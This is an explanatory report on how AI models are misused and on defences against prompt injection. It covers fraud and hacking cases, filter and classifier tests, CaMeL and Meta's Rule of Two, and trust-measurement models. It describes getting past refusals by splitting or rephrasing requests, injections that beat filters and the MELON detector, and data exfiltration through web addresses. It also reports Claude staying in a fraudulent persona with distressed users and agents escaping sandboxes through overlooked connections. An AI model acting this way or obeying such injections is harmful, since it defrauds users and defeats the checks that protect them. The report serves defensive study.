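Combining records can also do harm that no single record would. In spring 2026 one French-speaking activist used Claude in attacks on 42 organisations, including political parties, media outlets and think tanks, and got into at least 14. The activist then built a dark-web search engine that combined the stolen material with data from older leaks, tens of millions of rows in all. Anyone could use it to look up people affiliated with a political movement by name. A few years ago this would have taken a team of programmers.

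Anthropic describes a similar use of Claude by what it believes was a Chinese state-aligned operation. The operation compiled files on religious leaders across Asia, each with a section for scandals and other leverage. One operator appears to have done the work of a team of analysts. Most of the material was public, so there was no break-in for the people in the files to notice.

### Fraud and persuasion

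A China-based studio used Claude to run fake profiles on more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. During two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted over 4,700 AI personas, at least 25,000 people who talked to them, and about 2.36 million messages, or roughly 169,000 a day. A person writing one message a minute for eight hours would write 480, so the studio would have needed about 350 full-time writers to produce that many. Users had a limited allowance of messages and paid for more.

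The studio still needed people for video calls and for following users on social media, which made the apps seem genuine. It mixed about one real gig worker into the feed for every three AI personas.

The instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation showed that the users were being charged under false pretences. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character anyway, including with users who had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress.

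Fraud of this kind doesn't depend on AI. Sophos investigated a fake investment scheme that took hundreds of thousands of pounds from one British victim after months of online "lessons". The lessons were about AI, but a different person ran each persona in the group chats, apparently from a script. AI lets a fraudster run many more such conversations, though it is less clear that it makes each one more profitable.

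*AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, reports that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. But those experiments supplied an audience, which propagandists have to find for themselves. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, and most of those that Anthropic identified drew little visible response, which may partly be because Anthropic interrupted the operation early. Of the nine influence operations in Anthropic's report, those that reached the most people used state media outlets that already had listeners.

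### A 32-step attack on a simulated company

Cases from real accounts show what criminals have tried, but not how often attempts at a known task succeed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured this with "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network that an agent must take over in 32 steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers its test of the model, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, in 3 of 10 attempts.

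In May a newer version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 managed 3, according to AISI. A long chain of steps makes small improvements count for a lot. If every step has the same independent chance *s* of success, then

P(whole attack succeeds) = *s*^32

A 30% success rate requires *s* to be about 96.3%, and a 60% rate requires about 98.4%, so a small increase in the model's reliability at each step doubles the success rate. The formula is a simplification, since an agent can often retry a failed step.

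Ten attempts is also a small sample, so two equally good models would differ by three or more successes in about one comparison in four. "Cooling Tower", a seven-step simulated attack on an industrial control system, provides better evidence of progress. The newer Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had completed it before.

Neither result shows that the model could take over a well-defended company. The simulated networks in the April tests had no active defenders or security monitoring, so an agent could act conspicuously without being caught. In the real campaign, sustained activity led to GTG-1002's detection. AISI says its evidence doesn't show how the models would perform against defended business systems, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The tests are a better guide to the risk for a small firm that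 doesn't monitor its security alerts.

### Faster attacks, few new kinds

Sophos concludes that AI makes attacks faster but adds few new kinds. The attacker with a dozen agents did in days what would normally take weeks, but still had to get in, move around and carry data out in ways that defenders can observe. Sophos has an interest in this conclusion because it sells products that look for such activity. Anthropic, whose interests are different, reached much the same view. None of the hacking operations in its 2026 report depended on an entirely new technique, and people still chose the targets and decided how to make money from the results.

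But the speed of attacks matters in itself. In June 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA ordered federal agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws within three days, citing AI as one reason. Attackers had exploited a flaw in LiteLLM within 36 hours of its disclosure. An organisation that took the full three days to fix it would still have been vulnerable when the attacks began, whether or not the attackers used AI.

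Most attackers seem to use AI for preparation. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About 67% had used Claude to develop malware, but only 6.5% had used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network.

Guru and colleagues also scored each account from 0 to 100 by adding points for the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed and the possible impact. They added the points rather than multiplying them so that someone who builds working malware still scores highly when there is no known victim. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. This doesn't mean that more attacks succeeded, because the scores measure how worrying an account is. They also acknowledge that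 better detection may account for part of the rise.

A user's technical skill was weakly related to the rest of the score, with a correlation of 0.28. The number of techniques didn't indicate risk well either. GTG-1002 got the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many. GTG-1002 stood out because its program let Claude carry out one stage after another with little human help.

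All these figures exclude attacks in which nobody noticed the use of AI. Sophos learned about the dozen agents only because the attacker left the agents' work on a device the company could examine. Malware written with a model's help usually looks like any other malware, so investigators are probably undercounting AI-assisted attacks.

The evidence on biological weapons is thinner. A randomised laboratory trial with 153 participants found that AI gave novices no statistically significant help on the trial's main measure. That result doesn't rule out a modest benefit, and the trial used models from mid-2025. It also provides little evidence about experts. Anthropic describes five cases of research that could serve either medicine or weapons, all involving working scientists. The company doesn't claim that any of them meant harm. It says that its 2025 models were well below the level needed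 to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous work, but that it can't give the same assurance about its current models.

### Refusals and classifiers

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but this works best against people who are open about what they want. Anthropic reports that Claude refused about nine in ten of an Iranian group's direct requests for malicious software, but the group had more success after splitting the work into smaller tasks. In another case, Claude refused to write a report for a Chinese surveillance programme. When the user rephrased the request, Claude gave guidance that named ten private citizens for the authorities to "control".

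More training can make a model harder to persuade into helping with harmful tasks, but often the request doesn't reveal a harmful purpose. A security tester and an attacker may ask for the same network scan. Refusing both makes the model less useful to the tester, but if it helps both, it can't identify the attacker unless he later reveals his purpose.

Classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers, have the same problem. Suppose a service gets a million security questions a month, of which 1,000 are malicious. A classifier that catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will block 950 malicious requests and about 9,990 legitimate ones. More than nine in ten blocked requests would be legitimate. A developer can loosen the classifier to block fewer legitimate requests, but then more attacks get through.

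Anthropic's biology classifiers confined one researcher's work on dangerous bird flu viruses to the company's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help. But two projects on venoms and toxins went ahead almost unhindered, because the classifier targets known weapons and the same research could lead to painkillers. Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't reliably allow good uses and block bad ones without information about the user's intentions.

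Users who are refused may also just go elsewhere. One platform that resold access to Claude and served many virologists automatically sent a competitor's more permissive model the requests that Claude would refuse.

### Bans and restricted access

Banning an account cuts off the operator's access and often interrupts their work, but a determined operator can open another. One person in Bangladesh who mass-produced fake political news went through 29 Claude accounts. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the virologists' platform, its operator returned within days.

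Some attackers use other people's accounts. In the ShinyHunters cases, one attacker ran further attacks for about three weeks using a key stolen from a victim. The activity appears to come from the victim, who also pays for it, and shutting off the key can interrupt the victim's legitimate service.

Banning a user does not undo work they have already finished. A consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service that covers about 25 million SIM cards and can produce a file on any phone number without a court order. Anthropic closed the account, but the platform runs on the agency's own computers with a different model, so the ban did not affect it.

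Developers increasingly reserve the most dangerous abilities for customers they have vetted. Guru and colleagues explain that Anthropic blocks clearly prohibited hacking requests on its most capable models and handles riskier but potentially legitimate requests through a Cyber Verification Program for defenders. OpenAI similarly restricts access to the strongest cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra. Vetting addresses who is making a request and why, which a classifier can't determine.

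Much of the burden of vetting falls on honest users. A large bank's security team can easily prove what it does, while a student, a volunteer who maintains open-source software or a researcher in an unsupported country may not be able to. Anthropic also says that safe access to advanced biology will require signals about a user's institution and some data retention, but a laboratory with confidential work may not want its questions kept. Stolen credentials remain a problem, since a vetted account is worth more to a thief than an ordinary one.

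Restrictions also become less useful as other models catch up. AISI found that the best open-weight model for hacking, GLM-5.2, was 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model without an account, so its developer can't ban them. At the current gap, restricting a model with a new hacking ability gives defenders perhaps half a year to find and fix the flaws it exposes, and only defenders with access can use the model to do so.

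## Technical defences and what they cost

Refusals and bans target the person operating an AI system. They do little for an honest user whose email assistant reads a hostile message, because nothing about that user's account or request looks wrong. Developers can instead filter outside text, train the model to ignore commands in it, keep that text away from the part of the system that chooses actions, limit what the system can do, or have a person approve risky steps. Each defence makes the assistant somewhat less useful. In the extreme case, an assistant that never opened email would be immune to hostile messages but couldn't help the user with legitimate ones.

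Researchers often measure protection and usefulness together on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office, messaging, travel and banking tasks. In the attacked version of a task, something the agent reads contains an instruction injected by an attacker, such as an order to send money to a stranger. Software then checks whether the agent did what the user asked and whether it did what the attacker wanted. The attack success rate is the share of attacked tasks in which the agent carries out the attacker's instruction. If the attacker has several attempts at a task, the attack counts as successful when any of them works.

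### Filters and warnings

The defences that are easiest to deploy leave the model unchanged. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted text from outside text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. Filters such as PIGuard and Meta's PromptGuard are small separate models that scan incoming text and block anything resembling an injection. MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a harmless one to summarise what its tools returned. If the agent tries to take the same action both times, the outside text probably caused it, so MELON flags an attack.

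Developers can also train the model on examples of injected text so that it learns to carry on with the user's task. MetaSecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3, was trained this way.

The researchers who proposed these defences mostly reported attack success rates near zero, but they had usually tested against a fixed list of old attacks or against weak automated ones. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences the way a determined attacker would. The team included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In their AgentDojo tests, one language model proposed hostile texts, software tried them on the defended agent, and another model scored how close each came to success. The first model then improved on earlier attempts, for up to 800 tries per task. Here are the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent:

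| Defence | User's tasks completed, no attack | Hijacked by a standard attack | Hijacked by the adaptive search | Median tries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor (Google) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
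| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

Defences that train the model did no better than those that filter. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, but the search attack succeeded 96% of the time. Two of the 12 defences were meant to stop misuse by the user, and adaptive attacks beat those at least 96% of the time.

Testing a system only against fixed attacks can badly mislead its developer. GPT-5 Mini, with no added defence, withstood a standard fixed attack in every task, but an automated search for attacks hijacked it in 75% of them. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one participant succeeded in each of 29 combinations of task, model and defence, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

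The filters failed mainly because an effective injection can resemble ordinary text. One successful injection claimed that company policy required anyone rescheduling a meeting to delete a certain temporary file. A filter without access to the company's policies can't detect that this is false, and one strict enough to block it would also block a lot of ordinary office mail. MELON had a more specific weakness. Once the attacking model had information about how MELON worked, it wrote injections that instructed the agent to ignore them if it was only summarising, so the second run showed no sign of an attack.

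The filters' effect on usefulness is harder to estimate, and evidently depends on the model and the setup. PIGuard nearly halved the number of tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed, but a later study, *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found a slight gain with the small model Qwen3-4B and a loss of five percentage points with Llama-3.1-8B.

The loss of usefulness is clearer during an attack. PromptGuard stopped nearly all injections that imitated the hidden markers separating a chat's messages, but Qwen3-4B then completed only 16% of its users' tasks, half as many as with no defence. Such filters discard the whole document, including the part the user needs. An attacker who only wants an assistant to overlook an email could therefore add an obvious injection to it so that the filter discards it.

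Nasr and colleagues let their attackers see what the agent did after every try, and sometimes the filter's confidence score. Someone emailing a stranger's assistant normally sees neither. But an attacker can often buy the same product and practise on it, and the median successful search for an attack took only 13 to 46 tries in these tests. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters worth having against unsophisticated attackers.

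### Why variety matters more than number

Training a model on injected text can only teach it about the attacks in that text, so developers need a good supply of attacks. Many use automated red-teaming, in which one model learns to attack another. Each time an injection works, the attacking model gets a reward and the developer saves the text. The developer later trains the defended model on the saved texts.

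He et al. tested whether training a model on a larger collection of prompt injections defends it better. They ran two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B in 560 practice tasks. PISmith hijacked the model in 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer hijacked it in 33% and produced 4,282. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection, then attacked both copies with three methods not used to build either collection. On 40 hard AgentDojo tasks, the most successful method hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 tasks and the other copy in 11.

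The likely explanation is that the attack tools repeat themselves, since they earn the same reward for reusing a trick as for finding a new one. If telling the agent that the user's task is already finished works, a tool can phrase that claim in thousands of ways. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these judge variety by wording. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that RL-Hammer satisfied its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on the resulting attacks may learn to resist one trick very well and remain vulnerable to the rest.

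He and colleagues therefore built a tool that rewards new techniques. A language model describes how each successful injection works, and software condenses the descriptions into 32 basic techniques. Another model grades how fully the known techniques explain each new injection. The attack tool then earns an extra reward of

*s* × (1 − *E*)

where *s* is 1 if the injection worked and 0 if it didn't, and *E* is the grade on a scale from 0 to 1. An old trick in new words has an *E* near 1 and earns almost nothing. An original injection that fails also earns nothing.

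This tool collected 8,299 injections, more than either rival, and the copy of Qwen3-4B trained on them lost only 8 of the 40 tasks at worst. A large collection therefore does no harm if the additional attacks contain something new. The techniques in this collection also explained unfamiliar attacks better, with an average grade of about 0.6 compared with 0.2 for RL-Hammer. But nobody has checked the grading model against human judgement, and the collections differed in other ways.

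The gap between 19 and 11 is also the largest of four, one for each combination of two models and two training methods. In the other three, the collections differed by only one or two tasks, and the larger collection did better once. Across all four, the totals are 43 hijacked tasks out of 160 for PISmith's collections and 33 for RL-Hammer's. This is decent evidence that more attacks don't reliably help, but weak evidence that they do harm. The 40 tasks were also unusually vulnerable, because He and colleagues chose ones in which simple attacks had already succeeded against the unprotected Qwen3-4B.

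### PIPETTE's results

Hardening a model against prompt injection can make it so cautious that it stops work whenever a document looks suspicious. This helps it resist attacks but leaves users' legitimate tasks unfinished. After one standard form of training on RL-Hammer's injections, Llama-3.1-8B completed 15% of ordinary tasks, down from 40%.

PIPETTE, the full system that He and colleagues built, trains the model to check, before it acts, whether the text it has just read contains an instruction and whether every planned action serves the user's request. It also rewards individual tokens. Because the developer knows during training which text is the injection, the software can compare how likely each token would be if the model were told to ignore that text with how likely it would be if the model were told to obey it. Tokens that are more likely when the model is told to ignore the text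 earn a higher reward. This lets the model learn which part of a long answer went wrong, not just that the whole attempt failed.

The researchers then attacked three models with an adaptive search of up to 248 tries per task:

| Model | Hijacked before PIPETTE | Hijacked after | Ordinary tasks completed before | Ordinary tasks completed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7 of 40 | 1 of 40 | 40.2% | 41.2% |
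| Qwen3.6-27B | 28 of 40 | 2 of 40 | 93.8% | 92.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 37 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 50.5% | 49.5% |

These results are very good, with almost no effect on ordinary use. But the test had only 40 tasks, so each hijacking changes the rate by 2.5 percentage points.

The attacks were also much weaker than those of Nasr and colleagues. He and colleagues used the same type of search, but a model with 4 billion parameters wrote the injections instead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it had no information about how PIPETTE works. This weaker search succeeded in 5 of 40 tasks against an 8-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign, whereas Nasr and colleagues had hijacked the 70-billion-parameter version 96% of the time. The difference between the two versions may explain some of that gap, but PIPETTE's 10% and the earlier 90% clearly don't measure the same thing. He and colleagues acknowledge that a bigger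 budget might break more tasks.

Another approach adjusts a model while it runs. *TRUSTMI* (Lasnier, Froger and colleagues, 2026) adds a learned pattern to a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, to make it rely less on claims it can't verify. In the paper's example, a bank record contains an injected payment order. The adjusted model points out the order, ignores it and answers the user's question, while a model given the opposite adjustment sends the money. The same caution could easily make a model reject true information, and the researchers warn that indiscriminate distrust would block legitimate requests.

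### Keeping outside text away from decisions

In 2025, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL, which is designed on the assumption that outside text will sometimes fool a model. It uses two models, an idea Willison had proposed earlier. One plans without ever reading outside text, and the other reads that text but can't use tools.

Suppose a user asks the email assistant to send the latest gas bill to the address in the landlord's email. The planning model receives only this request and turns it into a short program. Simplified, it might look like this:

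```
message = find_email(sender="landlord")
address = ask_reader(message, "Where should the bill go?")
bill = find_file("latest gas bill")
send_email(to=address, attachment=bill)
```

Ordinary software called an interpreter runs the program line by line. At the second line, it passes the email to the reading model, which returns an address.

Suppose the email is a forgery that also contains an instruction to forward the user's bank statements. The planning model never receives that instruction. The reading model may well follow it, but it can only return text, which the interpreter stores as the address. No line of the program opens a bank statement, so the statements aren't forwarded.

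Separating the two models doesn't stop the forger from supplying a false address, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) points out, so CaMeL also labels every piece of data with its source and the people allowed to read it. Before the interpreter sends the email, it checks the labels against a policy written in code. The address came from an outside message and the bill is private, so a sensible policy blocks the email. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives an altered recipient as an example of what these labels catch.

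The same policy would block the action even if the email really came from the landlord, because a genuine new address has the same labels as a forged one. The user would have to confirm the address or add it to a list of contacts. Developers can write looser policies, but then more forgeries get through.

He and colleagues measured CaMeL on AgentDojo with two small models:

| | Qwen3-4B, no defence | Qwen3-4B with CaMeL | Llama-3.1-8B, no defence | Llama-3.1-8B with CaMeL |
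|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked, average of five fixed attacks | 33.3% | 1.7% | 13.5% | 1.3% |
| User's tasks completed, no attack | 61.9% | 57.7% | 40.2% | 41.2% |
| User's tasks completed under attack | 44.5% | 37.1% | 33.1% | 28.0% |

The remaining successes may be cases in which the attacker's text changed a value inside an action that the plan allowed.

Tests with fixed attacks made filters look stronger than they were, but this matters less for CaMeL because its main protection doesn't depend on recognising an attack. Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar designs out of their tests because the attacks were certain to fail in most of the tasks they had selected. They add that such designs suit a limited range of tasks and noticeably reduce usefulness. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the loss of usefulness as comparatively modest and predicts that it will shrink as models get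 better at planning and writing code.

Both assessments are plausible, because the loss depends on the task. AgentDojo probably overstates how well CaMeL performs, since an agent can plan many of the benchmark's tasks in advance. It can't do that for a request such as "do whatever my manager asks for in her latest email", because the right actions depend on text that the planning model isn't allowed to read, and better programming skills won't change that. CaMeL also doesn't prevent false summaries. If the user only wants to know what an email says, the reading model's answer goes straight to the screen, and a hostile email can still make the model leave out the landlord's warning.

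It is unclear how far CaMeL has spread beyond research. The Frontier Model Forum describes it as a novel design pattern and doesn't name a product that uses it.

### Least privilege and sandboxes

Restricting permissions works with any model, however easy it is to fool. Least privilege is the old security principle that a program should have only the access its job requires. An assistant that summarises mail, for example, does not need permission to delete it. A stricter version grants each permission for a single task and then withdraws it. The Frontier Model Forum sees promise in this but notes that much of an agent's value comes from recurring work. An assistant that updates a calendar from the inbox every day would need the same permission again each time.

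Companies often control access with logins, which are too coarse to control what agents do. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions someone has authorised. It advises security teams to verify who an agent is acting for and whether its task stays within permitted limits. The bank in the confused-deputy example could check only the login.

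A sandbox limits which files an agent can open and which servers it can contact. The software enforces these limits whatever the model produces, so no wording in an email can change them. But someone has to set the limits correctly. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a package store that their sandbox allowed, and Anthropic's models did so through a connection that should have been closed. Closing such gaps can also make an agent less useful, because a coding agent often needs to download packages to do its job.

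Some developers stop agents from automatically opening web addresses that aren't already in a public index. This would probably have blocked ShadowLeak, which put stolen data into a web address, since no index would list an address containing one person's private details. An attacker might get round the rule by publishing a page for each letter of the alphabet and having the agent visit them in an order that spells out the stolen data. The rule also stops agents from automatically opening legitimate links to private documents, which aren't in a public index.

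### The Rule of Two and the email assistant

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers developers a simple test for combining permissions. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three shouldn't run without supervision, such as a person approving its actions. The email assistant that reads mail from anyone, searches the inbox and pays bills has all three. Meta describes three ways to fix a similar assistant, each with its own drawbacks:

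| Property removed | How the assistant works | What the user loses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | It reads only mail from trusted senders | Help with mail from strangers, such as new customers | An attacker writes from a friend's hijacked account |
| B | It has no sensitive data, as in a test environment | Most of what an email assistant is for | It sends spam |
| C | It sends mail only to trusted recipients, or after the user approves | Automatic replies to new people | It gives a false summary, or the user approves carelessly |

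For most people, removing C is the best choice because the assistant can still read and search everything. Removing A is riskier than it looks because the self-spreading emails that Vassilev and colleagues describe would come from people the user trusts.

Because property C includes any change the agent can make, the rule also covers harms that the lethal trifecta leaves out, such as a forged invoice or a deleted inbox. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes. Replit's agent could have deleted the database with only properties B and C, a combination the rule allows.

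Memory creates another gap, because the rule applies to a single session. An assistant might save a note from a stranger's email in a session where it can't act, then load the note in a later session where it can. The later session has all three properties, even though the assistant reads no new mail. Meta suggests filtering data by author for coding agents, and this could also work for stored notes if the developer has recorded their sources.

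### Approval and habit

When an agent has to act on untrusted text, the usual safeguard is to ask the user first. This works if the user reads the request, understands it and is willing to say no, but users who are in the habit of approving requests are less likely to read them, understand them or refuse.

Suppose an agent asks for approval 50 times a day, or 12,500 times in a working year, and five of those requests result from attacks. A user who approves every request without reading it makes the right decision 99.96% of the time, and would see little evidence that reading them is worthwhile. Spending ten seconds on each request would take about 35 hours a year.

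For the same reason, a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. In this example, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.96% of requests and a careless one 100%. To find out whether its staff are paying attention, a company would have to include some harmful requests as a test and count how many the staff reject.

The Frontier Model Forum says that approval prompts may create an "illusion of oversight" when people click through them. Meta lists a user blindly confirming a warning as one way its rule can fail. Approval prompts can then increase risk, because a developer who believes someone is checking may grant an agent broader permissions.

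Asking the user for approval less often should help. If the assistant asks only before it pays a new payee, writes to a new address or permanently deletes something, the user might see two requests a day and have time to read them. But the developer then has to decide correctly which actions are safe without approval, and Cursor's list of approved commands shows how that can go wrong.

The approval request also has to show what the action will actually do. In Invariant Labs' demonstration, the approval window left out the stolen key, so even an attentive user would have approved. The safest source for this information is the software that carries out the action, because a hijacked model may describe the action falsely.

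Some systems work too fast for anyone to approve each step. The Frontier Model Forum observes that reviewing every output is impractical when agents work in parallel and influence one another. Meta is looking into oversight agents that could do some of the approving. An automated reviewer doesn't get tired, but it is another model that an attacker can try to fool. Experiments by Nasr and colleagues suggest testing it against attackers who know how it works.

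### Containing injection or making it rare

Developers disagree about how much to rely on each kind of defence. David C argues for designing systems on the assumption that an outsider can control the model. Meta calls prompt injection a fundamental, unsolved weakness of all language models, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* objects that prompting and training offer no formal guarantees. On this view, lowering the attack success rate helps, but an agent still should not have permissions that would be disastrous if an outsider controlled it.

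Others hope that training and layers of checks can make successful attacks rare enough to tolerate, as people tolerate some bank fraud. The progress of the best models in Anthropic's browsing tests supports this view. PIPETTE suggests that even small models can become much more resistant without becoming less useful. Strict containment also rules out many of the tasks people want agents to do. The Frontier Model Forum notes that fixed controls alone may not balance security and usefulness well, and that developers may therefore add classifiers.

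A rough calculation helps to show where each side is right:

expected yearly loss = hostile messages × success rate × loss per success

Suppose a large company's assistants receive 100,000 hostile messages a year and 0.2% of them work, about the rate for single attacks on Claude Opus 5 in the Gray Swan benchmark. That is 200 hijackings a year. If permissions limit each one to a £200 payment, the company loses at most £40,000, which it may accept in return for the time the assistants save. But if one hijacking can expose the whole customer database, cutting the number from 200 to 20 hardly helps, because the first one does most of the damage.

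The success rate is also the least dependable number in the formula. It comes from tests against known attackers and can rise suddenly when someone finds a new technique that works on every copy of a model, whereas a payment limit stays the same until somebody changes it. Containment is therefore much easier to justify where the harm would be severe or irreversible, while training and filters may be enough for small losses that the company can recover.

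The hardest case is an agent that reads text from strangers, holds private data and acts unsupervised in the background. Meta concedes that such agents are difficult to fit into its rule, because asking a person for approval would be disruptive or ineffective. A developer who releases one anyway is relying on the success rate of attacks staying low.

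## How users' trust in an AI system is measured

Few people who use an AI agent know how often attacks on it succeed when they decide whether to connect it to their inbox, whether to let it pay bills, and whether to read its messages before they go out. These decisions depend partly on trust, and psychologists studied trust in machines long before AI agents existed. Researchers have tried to measure it with formulas, questionnaires and records of what people do. These methods can give quite different results, and few deal with security directly.

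### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

In 1995 the management researchers Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman published a model of trust between people in organisations. They defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. Stanton and Jensen (2021), in *Trust and Artificial Intelligence*, a draft report for NIST, call their model the most widely cited work on the subject.

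In this model, people judge how trustworthy someone is by three qualities. Ability is skill at the task, benevolence is goodwill towards the person who is trusting, and integrity means keeping to principles that this person accepts. Some people are also more trusting by temperament. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman treat perceived risk separately, as a judgement of the situation's possible gains and losses, whoever the other party is. People take the risk if their trust is greater than the risk they perceive.

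In their 2004 review, *Trust in Automation*, John Lee and Katrina See treated trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour. Trust influences reliance but doesn't fully determine it, since a busy operator may use a machine he doubts. They also argued that designers should aim for appropriate reliance, where people depend on a machine as much as its abilities justify, and not simply for more trust.

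An email assistant's trustworthiness includes how well it resists hostile messages. Trust is how willing its owner is to let it act, and reliance is how much work the owner leaves to it. The three can change separately. If someone discovers an attack that works on the assistant, its trustworthiness falls, but the owner's trust stays the same until the owner hears about it. The owner may then trust the assistant less but keep using it because answering the mail by hand takes two hours.

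The three qualities also don't cover security well. An assistant can be very good at its job and come from a well-meaning company, and still follow a stranger's instructions. A new colleague with the same ability and goodwill would be unlikely to empty the company's account because of instructions in an email. People who judge the assistant as they would a colleague could easily miss this weakness.

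### NIST's formula

Stanton and Jensen tried to write trust as an equation:

trust = user trust potential × perceived system trustworthiness

User trust potential is a person's general readiness to trust AI, which may depend on personality, culture, age and technical experience. It accounts for differences between people who use the same machine. (An early researcher in the field, Bonnie Muir, pointed out that some people used cash machines and others avoided them, although the machines were identical.) The other factor breaks down further:

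perceived system trustworthiness = user experience × perceived technical trustworthiness

User experience is mostly how easy and pleasant the system is to use. Perceived technical trustworthiness is a sum over nine characteristics: accuracy, reliability, resiliency, objectivity, security, explainability, safety, accountability and privacy. Each one contributes

pertinence × sufficiency, where sufficiency = measured value / perceived risk

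Pertinence is how much a characteristic matters to the user in the situation. The user rates the pertinence of each of the nine characteristics from 1 to 10, and dividing each rating by the sum of all nine gives weights that add up to 1. The measured value runs from 0 to 1, and the user rates risk from 1 to 10.

Take an email assistant with a security value of 0.9 and an owner who gives security a pertinence of 0.3. While the assistant only summarises mail, the owner puts the risk at 2. Then the provider lets it send messages and pay bills, and the owner puts the risk at 8. Security's contribution changes as follows:

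before: 0.3 × 0.9 / 2 = 0.135

after: 0.3 × 0.9 / 8 ≈ 0.034

The assistant resists hostile mail just as well as before, but its owner has more to lose, so it makes sense that the same level of security supports much less trust.

The draft gives two examples, a doctor who uses a diagnostic system in a critical-care unit and a student who uses a music recommender. Both rate the pertinence of security at 3 out of 10. The diagnostic system has a security value of 99% and the music recommender 30%. The draft's printed weights for the doctor don't match its formula, which gives security a weight of 3/65, or about 0.046, rather than the printed 0.07. By the formula, security contributes about 0.005 to the doctor's score and 0.010 to the student's. The student's figure is higher, even though the music recommender is much less secure, mainly because a bad song recommendation does so little harm.

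### Where the formula goes wrong

Adding up the characteristics lets a strong one make up for one that is missing altogether. Consider two assistants at a risk of 2, again with a pertinence of 0.3 for security and 0.7 for everything else:

| | Security value | Value of everything else | Perceived technical trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 0 | 0.95 | 0.333 |
| Assistant B | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.328 |

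Assistant A has no security and comes out slightly ahead. The doctor's example has the same problem. She gives accountability the highest possible rating, and the system scores zero on it but still gets 74% of a perfect system's score at that level of risk. Multiplying the characteristics would prevent this, but then a single zero would make the whole trust score zero, even if the user hardly cares about that characteristic. Setting a minimum for each important characteristic would probably work better.

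Because the formula divides by risk, better security raises the technical trustworthiness score least when the user has the most to lose. Raising an assistant's security from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.015 to the score at a risk of 2 but only 0.004 at a risk of 8, where even a perfect assistant can't score above 0.125. This seems backwards, unless the user also gives security much more weight as the risk rises.

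It is also unclear where users would get the measured value. Stanton and Jensen stress that trust depends on what users perceive, but their formula uses a technical measurement, such as a security test result, that most users never see.

Stanton and Jensen call the equation illustrative and don't claim to have tested it. They list seven open questions, including how to rate risk and what scale to use for sufficiency. NIST withdrew the draft in January 2023 without giving a reason in its notice. NIST's project page, *AI User Trust*, describes the work as a foundation for its newer research on measuring trust. The equation is useful for separating risk, security and temperament, but it isn't suited to calculating how much a real person trusts an actual system.

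### What trust questionnaires ask

Most researchers measure trust by asking people about it. The most widely used questionnaire comes from *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998), a study done for the US Air Force. Jian, Bisantz and Drury published it in a journal in 2000. Jian and colleagues wanted to start from what people mean by "trust", whereas earlier questionnaires had started from theories of trust.

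Seven graduate students of linguistics or English sorted 138 words by whether they had to do with trust, and suggested others. Next, 120 people rated how closely each of the 96 remaining words was related to trust or distrust. Another 30 people each compared all 435 possible pairs of the 30 words with the strongest ratings. The researchers then used a statistical method to group words with similar meanings, and wrote a statement for each group. For example, they wrote a statement that the system is deceptive for the group that included "deception", "lie", "phony" and "cheat".

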